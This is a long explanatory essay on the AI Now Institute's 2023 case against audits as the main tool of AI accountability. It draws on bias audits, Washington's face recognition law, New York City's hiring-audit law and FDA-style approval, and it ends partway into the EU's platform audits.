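# "Moving beyond audits": the AI Now Institute's case against audits as the main form of AI accountability

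## From outside investigations to an audit industry, 2016 to 2022

The AI Now Institute is a US policy research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. In April 2023 it published *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The report argued that audits should no longer be the primary policy response to harmful AI, but it did not call for abolishing them.

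AI Now made its argument after a quick change in who audited algorithms. In 2016 journalists and academics did the best-known audits, without the companies' consent. By 2022 companies were buying audits from consultancies, and legislators had begun to require them.

### What an audit is, and who performs it

An algorithmic audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations and is meant to help hold someone accountable for that system. The expectations may concern bias, accuracy, privacy or compliance with a law. The auditor may report to the company, a regulator, a court or the public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company.

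In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its systems. Amazon's staff, for example, found that a hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company abandoned it. That audit was unusual because it became public. In a second-party audit, the company pays a contractor. The firm pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired two computer scientists who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. In 2016, for example, the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed the scores that the firm Northpointe sold for predicting which defendants would reoffend. It found that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than they did white defendants.

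Auditors from outside a company often lack the access that its own auditors have. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditor lacked the data or technical access they needed, while 58% of second-party auditors and half of third-party auditors did. But half of the third-party auditors always published their findings, whereas companies seldom release the results of their internal reviews.

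### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Auditing got its prestige from third-party audits, above all *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose those countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale.

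The products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly overall, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. For darker-skinned women the error rate was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. For lighter-skinned men it was never above 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for well over half of the mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from some parliaments could explain the result. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types.

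The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each company's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

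| Company | Named in the first study | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Each new version improved most for darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that publicly naming a company can lead it to improve its product, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and five companies are a small sample. The figures cover only one task and products from 2017 and 2018. A later study of 189 face recognition algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common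 for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

The vendors' responses to the audit can support either side of the later dispute about audits. The finding led IBM to improve its product, but IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while the outside researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the predictions in which its software was more than 99% confident. The finding also led IBM to assemble a more diverse set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, which created a new privacy problem because Flickr's users had never agreed to that use.

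Campaigners and shareholders also cited the study when they pressed Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned their own agencies from using the technology. In June 2020, during the protests against police racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law. The audit was only one of several causes of these decisions, but people who wanted bans used it as evidence, which suggests that audits and bans need not compete.

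### Audits for hire

By then a market for audits had formed. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, had founded the auditing firm ORCAA. The large consultancies PwC and Deloitte offered audits, and Google and IBM had teams that reviewed other firms' products. Lawmakers added to the demand. New York City passed a law in 2021 that required bias audits of hiring software, and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 required audits of very large online platforms.

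Companies soon faced criticism for how they used the audits they paid for. Critics accused HireVue, another seller of hiring software, of misrepresenting the results of an audit by ORCAA and of releasing the full report only under a non-disclosure agreement. The methods and results of the pymetrics audit were published at a peer-reviewed conference, but many members of that conference objected in an open letter that pymetrics was advertising a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had co-written. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) concluded in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that disclosing who funds a study is not enough to manage such conflicts of interest.

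Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know how typical these problems were. Raji and Buolamwini had worked on the face analysis audits. The three listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing, held ten interviews and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standard framework with standard tools; most had built their own. About three quarters checked a system's accuracy and its training data, but only about half checked whether people harmed by the system had any way to report the harm. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven sent documentation of some kind and four sent results, although 82% favoured publication in principle. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients kept them from sharing more.

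The auditors also had little power over the companies. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the company then did not make, and 65% had clients who would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. Many never got to make recommendations because the companies did not want an audit. One internal auditor said companies avoid audits because if they look for a problem, they will find one and then have to fix it.

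These percentages rest on a few dozen auditors, most respondents lived in the United States, and nobody knows how well they represent the trade. The respondents ranked a legal requirement for audits first among 13 possible measures, and 95% supported one, either for all systems or for high-stakes ones. These policy answers need even more caution, because the researchers had chosen people who worked on or near audits. The survey does show that the field's own members knew its weaknesses well and took them as reasons for stronger audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues agreed, and recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people most at risk of harm, and some way of evaluating the auditors.

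The respondents disagreed about how precisely the law should define an audit, and this disagreement mattered later. Just under half wanted the law to specify exactly what an audit includes. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that disingenuous businesses would otherwise rush to fill the role. Slightly more than half preferred general standards, and O'Neil feared that legislators would write too narrow a definition. Both feared an outcome in which a company could meet its legal duty with a poor audit.

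### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022) examines that outcome. Audit-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using a weak or ill-defined audit to gain credit for good conduct while a problem continues. A bad audit can therefore be worse than none. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, poor audits are at best meaningless, and at worst deflect attention from the harm or even excuse it.

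Goodman and Tréhu discuss two cases from outside bias testing, one of which is Facebook's civil rights audit. In 2018, under pressure from civil rights groups, Facebook engaged Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, to examine its policies on issues such as voter suppression, hate speech and advertising. Because Facebook commissioned the work, it was a second-party audit in the terms above. The final report, in July 2020, harshly criticized the company, above all for leaving up certain posts by President Trump. The auditors published this criticism, which would have been very unlikely if the audit were purely public relations. The audit's weakness was that the auditors had no power to make Facebook act on the report. The company could choose which recommendations to follow, while citing the audit as proof that it took civil rights seriously.

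In the other case, the audits were legally required. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has settled privacy cases by ordering companies to obtain regular assessments from an outside professional. Google accepted such an order in 2011, after a dispute over its social network Buzz, and had to submit an assessment every two years for twenty years. PwC carried out the first one in 2012 and judged Google's privacy controls effective. That same year, Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, in breach of the order that required the assessments. PwC had examined whether Google's privacy programme was working as designed, and a programme can work as designed even when the company breaks its promises to users.

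Goodman and Tréhu object to the lack of standards for audits, but they still think audits can help meet what they see as an urgent need to govern algorithms. Someone would first have to settle who conducts the audits, what they cover, what they are for and which standards apply. Goodman later gave AI Now feedback on its 2023 report, which went further in arguing against audits than she and Tréhu had.

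### Older and deeper objections

The Google assessments fit a pattern that the accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment, and Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. He also argued that auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control more than its work, and that organisations reshape themselves so that they can be audited.

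This does not prove that audits fail. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addresses three criticisms of his earlier work: that he wrote mostly about Britain, chose cases in which auditing was already established, and never explained what keeps the process going. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) also takes a milder view than he did originally, holding that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may strengthen them.

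Better standards would address much of what Power and the writers on audit-washing complain of, but not the argument Gansky and McDonald (2022) make in *CounterFAccTual*. They criticize the research community around FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, especially for trying to secure justice at the design stage by documenting datasets and models more fully. They argue that these researchers assume courts and regulators are ready to use the documents, when many of those institutions are failing. The researchers also assume that someone will build the system, which leaves no room for the question "even if a system executed its task perfectly, would it be just?"

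Gansky and McDonald do not attack auditing itself, and part of their criticism does not apply to some audits. ProPublica examined a system in use, with real defendants, which is where they want attention to go. The question about perfect performance is harder for an audit to avoid. Software that guessed everyone's gender equally well would have passed the Gender Shades test, but the police could still have used accurate face analysis to follow people around a city, and an error rate has no bearing on whether they should.

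In October 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to Congress about Facebook, O'Neil raised a practical difficulty with audits in *Facebook’s Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*. She was an auditor herself and had no commercial reason to raise it. When she audits an algorithm, she lists the groups it affects, usually ten or twelve, designs statistical tests for unfair treatment of each, and then suggests remedies. She wrote that for Facebook's news feed the list of groups would never end, and the audit "would invariably miss something important". She doubted that any auditor in 2016 could have foreseen how Facebook would become a tool for genocide in Myanmar. She wrote that she would never take on the job of fixing Facebook's algorithm.

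She still supported measurement. She proposed that the FTC list outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as self-harm among teenage girls, and order Facebook to hand over the data needed to test whether its algorithms contributed to them. The FTC could then hold the company liable.

### AI Now before 2023

AI Now first asked for more auditing. The first recommendation of its 2017 report was that core public agencies stop using unaudited "black box" systems. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018) turned this into a procedure, modelled on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies must write before major projects. An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's likely effects, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses it.

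Under the 2018 plan, an agency would have to announce an automated system, describe its purpose and reach, assess its likely errors, biases and harms, and explain how outside researchers would get access, all before committing to use it. The public could then comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it. Once the system was running, the researchers would have ongoing access to "review, audit, and assess" it. Reisman and colleagues considered this outside review an advantage over the data protection assessments required by European law, which include no outside review and are not made public. They also wrote that impact assessments would not solve every problem, and that communities should be able to decide whether a system was acceptable at all.

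The 2018 plan covered governments, which can read an assessment, listen to objections and decline to sign the contract. By 2022 auditing had spread mostly among private companies, where the seller of a system often chose and paid the auditor, and no public body was in a position to refuse the product. Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the plan, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". She said company lawyers would not allow internal audits, because part of limiting liability is being able to deny knowledge of the harm. She also contributed to the April 2023 report in which AI Now asked policymakers to stop relying on audits as the main form of AI accountability.

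## The argument of the 2023 report and the rules it wants instead

Kak and Myers West recommend displacing audits as the primary policy response, and they include impact assessments and data-access mandates in that recommendation. Data-access mandates legally require a company to give regulators or approved researchers access to its data. All of these measures make a company inspect, document or disclose something, but none forbids it to do anything. The argument mainly concerns the largest technology companies, because they can afford any amount of procedure.

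### Six premises

"Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits", a chapter of the report, bases its case for the recommendation on six premises, some of which have much more supporting evidence than others.

1. Nobody has agreed on what counts as algorithmic harm, so whoever runs an audit can choose the scope that threatens the company least. The AI Now Institute gives the European Union's Digital Services Act as an example. The act requires audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase broad enough to leave the auditor great discretion, and Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods. Better drafting might not solve the problem. The harm that a social media algorithm does depends on the country and the people it reaches, which is close to O'Neil's reason for refusing to take on Facebook.

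2. Audits examine how a system performs and leave the company's business model alone. The evidence comes mostly from research on bias testing, the most mature kind of audit. Testers usually measure bias in laboratory-like conditions, away from the places where people use the software. They express fairness as a number, which hides the value judgements behind it. They also rarely ask about competition, for instance whether one company's hold over data is itself the problem.

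3. Broader audits remain mostly theory, and they load work onto researchers and affected communities. A "socio-technical" audit studies the people and institutions around a system as well as its code. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) endorsed much of this approach in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, however, and the AI Now Institute asks why a developer would follow it against its own business goals. This premise has the thinnest support. One of the outside audits that the institute praises, Evani Radiya-Dixit's 2022 study of face recognition by the police in London, has the title *A Sociotechnical Audit*. Such audits were therefore possible, although an outside researcher again did the work.

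4. Data-access mandates also shift work onto outsiders, and they make companies the gatekeepers. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers must belong to an academic institution and prove their expertise, which may shut out journalists and campaigners. Companies can plead that a request is too burdensome or claim trade secrecy over the findings. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. But Meta did this before the act existed, so the episode is at least as good an argument for a legal right of access. The AI Now Institute itself calls access to platform data necessary and objects only when it replaces other rules.

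5. The industry backs these procedures because it can absorb them as a cost of doing business. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon had all publicised internal audit tools. At a congressional hearing in September 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's. That is evidence that business preferred voluntary frameworks to binding rules, but not that it wanted compulsory audits. Myers West still makes a similar complaint. In an April 2026 Guardian article that the AI Now Institute excerpts, Myers West said that an OpenAI policy paper sounded like a call for oversight, while the company had lobbied for a strongly deregulatory administration.

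6. Audits therefore lend legitimacy to systems already in use and displace stronger rules. Kak and Myers West point to a steady stream of proposals that treat auditing as the main policy towards AI. They write that in an ideal world such measures would exist alongside clear standards and outright prohibitions, but that this is not what they see happening.

### Not enough, or in the way?

These premises support a modest claim, that audits are not enough to control harmful AI, and a stronger one, that audits crowd out better rules. The evidence on vague standards, narrow tests and overworked researchers supports the modest claim well. Many auditors would agree with it, since most of those surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had seen companies ignore their recommendations.

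The difference matters for policy because, if audits are merely insufficient, a legislature can keep them and add bans. Only the strong claim gives campaigners a reason to be wary of an otherwise harmless audit law.

Counting audit proposals cannot establish the strong claim that audits displace bans. Lawmakers may pass audit laws because bans lack the votes, and the AI Now Institute acknowledges that procedural rules are more politically feasible because companies object to them less. The claim needs evidence of what would have happened without the audit proposals. Good evidence would be a ban that had a majority in a legislature until an audit bill drew votes away, a company that offered to accept audits if lawmakers dropped a ban, or a comparison showing that states with audit laws went on to pass fewer bans than similar states without them. Cases in which an audit helped a ban to pass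 would count against the claim, and campaigners did use Gender Shades to help pass bans.

### Washington state's face recognition law

The main example of displacement in *Confronting Tech Power* is a law that Washington state passed in 2020. Kak and Myers West write that technology companies responded to calls for bans on face recognition by claiming to support regulation while backing measures weak enough to undercut bolder reform. Microsoft supported the Washington law, which by their account prescribed audits and stakeholder engagement when many advocates wanted a ban on police use.

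That account is only partly accurate. The statute, Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, in force since July 2021, does not require regular independent audits. It requires a state or local agency to write an impact assessment, called an "accountability report", before it buys or uses a face recognition service, and to hold a public comment period and at least three community meetings before finishing the report. An agency that will use the service for decisions with legal effects must also test it first in working conditions. Vendors must provide a technical interface through which outsiders can test for accuracy and unequal performance, but the law does not require anyone to run these outside tests. If such a test finds material unfair differences between groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them.

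The law also sets limits that Kak and Myers West do not mention. An agency needs a warrant for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking, except in an emergency or when a court allows it to look for a missing person or identify a dead person. It may not apply the technology to people because of their religion, politics or race. Police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Some of these are bright-line rules, which forbid something outright with no case-by-case weighing, but together they fall far short of a ban on police use.

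The Washington state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union strongly opposed the bill. It objected that no regulator had to approve the accountability reports and that agencies would face no consequences for ignoring the law. Both objections apply to the statute, which requires an agency only to submit its report to a city council or similar body and sets no penalties.

Lawmakers had considered stronger rules. A House committee had amended the bill so that the council would have to adopt the report in a public meeting before the agency could use the technology, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). Agencies already using it would have had to stop until they complied. The final law has neither provision, and it exempts existing contracts from the reporting rules until renewal. When signing the bill, the governor also vetoed a task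 force that would have included community representatives.

Microsoft thought bans on facial recognition went too far, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Governor Signs Facial Recognition Law Curbing Use* (2020). The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a senior program manager at the company. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, its president, Brad Smith, complained that earlier debates had stalled over whether to ban the technology, and praised legislators for asking "not just" whether to use it "but how". The ACLU wanted affected communities to decide "if, and not just how". Both sides thus saw the law as an alternative to a ban. Nguyen argued that checks were urgent because agencies were already using the technology with little concern for its moral implications.

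The claim that the law kept advocates from winning a ban is harder to support. According to the Washington House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 1654*, a bill introduced in January 2019 would have prohibited state and local government from using face recognition. Later that session, the House Appropriations Committee replaced it with *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), whose operative section would only have stopped police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The committee had therefore dropped the prohibition a year before the Microsoft-backed law passed.

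But Microsoft was also active in that session. GeekWire's *Microsoft president says WA state privacy bill impact facial recognition technology globally* reported that the company had endorsed a privacy bill requiring vendors to open their software to third-party testing, and opposed a rival bill. The softer privacy bill may therefore have drawn support away from the moratorium from the start, or the moratorium may never have had the votes.

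In 2020 Representative Debra Entenman sponsored a second moratorium bill, which also failed. She then voted in committee for the strengthened version of Nguyen's bill. Her switch fits the strong claim, but it also fits the ordinary habit of voting for the best bill available. The Washington case is good evidence that a company promoted testing and reporting in place of a ban, but weak evidence that a ban would otherwise have passed.

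### What AI Now concedes

The AI Now Institute still sees value in auditing. It credits outside audits, including Gender Shades and ProPublica's, with spurring campaigns against harmful systems. It wants legal protection for researchers who work in good faith without a company's permission, especially those who collect data from websites automatically and risk prosecution under the US anti-hacking law. It also sees promise in "governance audits", which a group of British regulators described in 2022. These require a company to document who designs, manages and oversees an algorithm. Publishing that information might achieve more than another technical test, because companies keep so much of their decision-making secret.

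"Moving beyond audits" makes its most important concession about inspections by regulators. Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithms of the travel website Trivago in a case about deceiving consumers. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated how political campaigns targeted voters, and in 2022 it fined the face recognition company Clearview AI more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data on people in the UK. The AI Now Institute contrasts these inspections with broad audits. The regulators asked a narrow question, whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard, and typically weighed the technical findings alongside other evidence, such as testimony from executives.

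Such an inspection is itself an algorithmic audit, but the inspector has legal authority and no contract with the company. Much of AI Now's criticism therefore applies to audits that lack a legal standard and an authority to enforce it, and a legislature could supply both. These regulators acted after the companies had deployed their systems, however, whereas Kak and Myers West want companies to face scrutiny before harm occurs, and a legislature could not fix that delay as easily.

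### Bans and proof before release

Kak and Myers West propose a remedy with two parts. The first is a set of structural curbs, AI Now's term for measures that limit what companies may build, sell or own. They cite the city bans on face recognition, and they would ban emotion recognition, software that infers people's feelings, in every setting but particularly at work. They argue that the science behind it is bad and that employers should not infer workers' inner states for profit, however accurate the software.

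The second part would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems are fit for release instead of leaving the public and regulators to show that they do harm. Kak and Myers West borrow the idea from food, medicine and finance. A large bank's actions, like a technology company's, have effects that are diffuse and hard to predict. They argue that after repeated crises, most people accept that banks should have to show that they are limiting the danger.

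Four months later, the AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) turned these ideas into a programme. The institute released it with two other campaign groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Accountable Tech (2023) presented it as an antidote to self-regulation. The programme has three principles: enforce existing laws immediately, write bright-line rules that are easy to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

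The proposed bans cover emotion recognition, predictive policing, face recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Another proposal would stop dominant cloud computing providers from owning large-scale commercial AI products, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the computing power that their competitors need. This proposal is the clearest example of a rule aimed at the business rather than the AI system, and no audit of a model could achieve the same result.

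The AI Now Institute and its partners again criticise frameworks that "rely primarily on auditing", especially when companies audit themselves or hire the auditor. They argue that such frameworks strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. Their proposed rules still include audits. Before releasing a system, a company would document foreseeable harms and show that the system works as advertised, and regulators could demand more tests before approving it. After release, the company would publish annual assessments of the system's effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent audits by third parties who have full access to the data.

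This is consistent with the 2023 report, because the audits only check a system that has already passed a harder test. But the programme does not specify who would choose and pay the auditors. If the company does, they are second-party auditors, which the programme criticises.

### Does proof before release need an audit?

A company can prove that a system is fit for release only if someone assesses it against a standard, so the remedy depends on something very like an audit. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) uses the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines to show how this might work. The study came out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI, and many participants thought an "FDA for AI" was not the answer, at least in that exact form.

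A drug company first applies for permission to test a new drug on people. It agrees with FDA staff on "end points", the outcomes that will count as success, such as lower blood pressure. It then runs clinical trials, usually in three or four phases, and submits the results. FDA staff review the results and analyze the data themselves, sometimes contradicting the company's analysis. The company cannot market the drug unless the agency is satisfied that the benefits outweigh the risks.

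In auditing terms, the company conducts a first-party audit and a public body then checks it. Several of AI Now's objections to ordinary audits no longer apply, because the company and the regulator agree on the standard in advance, the company pays to produce the evidence, and a bad result keeps the product off the market. The AI Now Institute contrasts this with red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Companies usually choose the methods and measures for red teaming themselves, and the tests look for weaknesses without showing that the product works. The institute also expects compulsory documentation to make external audits more effective. Audits would still have a place, but they would be secondary to a regulator's power to refuse a product.

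This regulatory model works best for AI built for a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can say what the product is supposed to do. The AI Now Institute finds the difficulty potentially intractable for the general-purpose models underneath such applications, because nobody can list all their uses, and so all their harms, in advance. The 2023 report criticizes audits for lacking an agreed standard of harm, and the same criticism applies to AI Now's own remedy. The institute suggests that the regulation of systemic risk in finance may be a better guide for these general-purpose models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data.

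Requiring approval also does not settle whose benefit should count. Patients take drugs for their own benefit, but employers use hiring software on other people, so software that works exactly as an employer wishes could still be bad for applicants. The AI Now Institute therefore wants regulators to measure benefits to society and not only profit or growth. Deciding which benefits count is more a political judgement than a technical one, which is a reason to keep outright bans for uses that no level of performance could justify.

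Finally, a regulator can lose its independence much as a hired auditor can. The AI Now Institute warns that approval could become "check-box certification", and the FDA's record gives some grounds for this concern. By one 2022 estimate, fees from applicant companies paid for 65% of the agency's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use them. Fast-track approval was meant for unusually innovative drugs, but 60% of new drugs went through at least one such route in 2019, with limited evidence of extra benefit to patients. An AI regulator would probably also have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose products it would be judging.

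## What audit laws and bans have done since 2023

Kak and Myers West wrote "Moving beyond audits" before regulators began enforcing the two best-known audit laws, New York City's law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act. Employers and platforms have since published audits under these laws. The EU and several American cities have also banned some uses of AI.

### New York City's hiring audits

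New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool must have an auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. These are second-party audits because the employer hires the auditor, although the law calls the auditors independent.

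The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 women and 250 men apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the women (20%) and 75 of the men (30%). The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, 20/30, or 0.67. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 would require the employer in this example to publish the 0.67, but it sets no minimum ratio, so the law would let the employer keep using the software.

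Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites for audits in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers outside professional work.

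The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers without audits should have had one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

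For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found that nearly all of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to place an audit in the 53%.

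The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. In the example above, there might have been another 50 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 250, or 16%, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would have been below 0.8.

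Some audits barely examined the software's effects. An auditor may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and some audits used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. One audit that relied entirely on test data displayed every result in green, meaning "clear". Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. These are fairly clear cases of audit-washing, and the law allowed much of what made them possible.

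Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. The law places duties only on the employer, although the software vendor usually holds the data that an audit needs. Auditors described vendors that resisted sharing data and confidentiality agreements that blocked access. One auditor's client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half male and half female. Another auditor admitted that it would be very easy to choose the rows of data that gave "stellar results".

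Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a discrimination case, which would be much more expensive than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish them.

The interviewees did report some benefits. One auditor said the work had led clients to write down how their systems operated and given their staff a language for discussing them. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Groves worked, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

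### How much of the failure is auditing's fault?

Enforcement was so poor that almost any law would have failed. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about a tool if they did not know an employer was using it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

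The department may now enforce the law better. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The department also has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If many more employers publish audits once they expect to be fined, that would show that weak enforcement caused much of the early failure.

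The narrow scope, the employers' discretion and the lack of a pass mark or public register are likewise faults of this law. A legislature could correct them all and still rely on audits, so they don't show that auditing is a bad method, only how weak an audit law can be by the time it passes. Participants who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. This complicates AI Now's claim that industry backs audits because it can absorb the cost, since the companies in New York fought to keep the audits from applying to them.

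Other problems come more from auditing itself. An outside auditor depends on data that someone else holds and must make many choices about how to use it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells audits, also list problems with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it covers. A better law could give auditors a right to the vendor's data and specify a sampling method, but auditors would still lack data on the race of applicants who declined to state it.

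The impact ratio also only compares results between groups. Software that picked applicants at random would, over enough applicants, score close to 1.0 for every group, but it would be useless for finding good workers. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't provide the proof of fitness that AI Now wants from companies. An auditor could test whether the software predicts good work, but only if the law required it or the client asked for it.

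New York provides little support for the stronger claim that audits crowd out bans. When the city consulted on its rules, civil society groups were split over whether to revise the audit law or scrap it. One local coalition objected that the law covered hiring but not the software that assigns or disciplines workers. That objection was about scope, and it gives no sign that a ban had enough votes to pass. WilmerHale reports that by November 2026 the city had also prohibited personalised pricing, with the support of the department that enforces the audit law. Pricing is a different problem from hiring, but evidently a city with an audit law can still pass a bright-line rule.

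### Platform audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act backs its audits with a much stronger regulator. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These are also second-party audits. The law tries to limit the conflict of interest by prohibiting fees that depend on the result and excluding auditors that, in the previous year, sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit.

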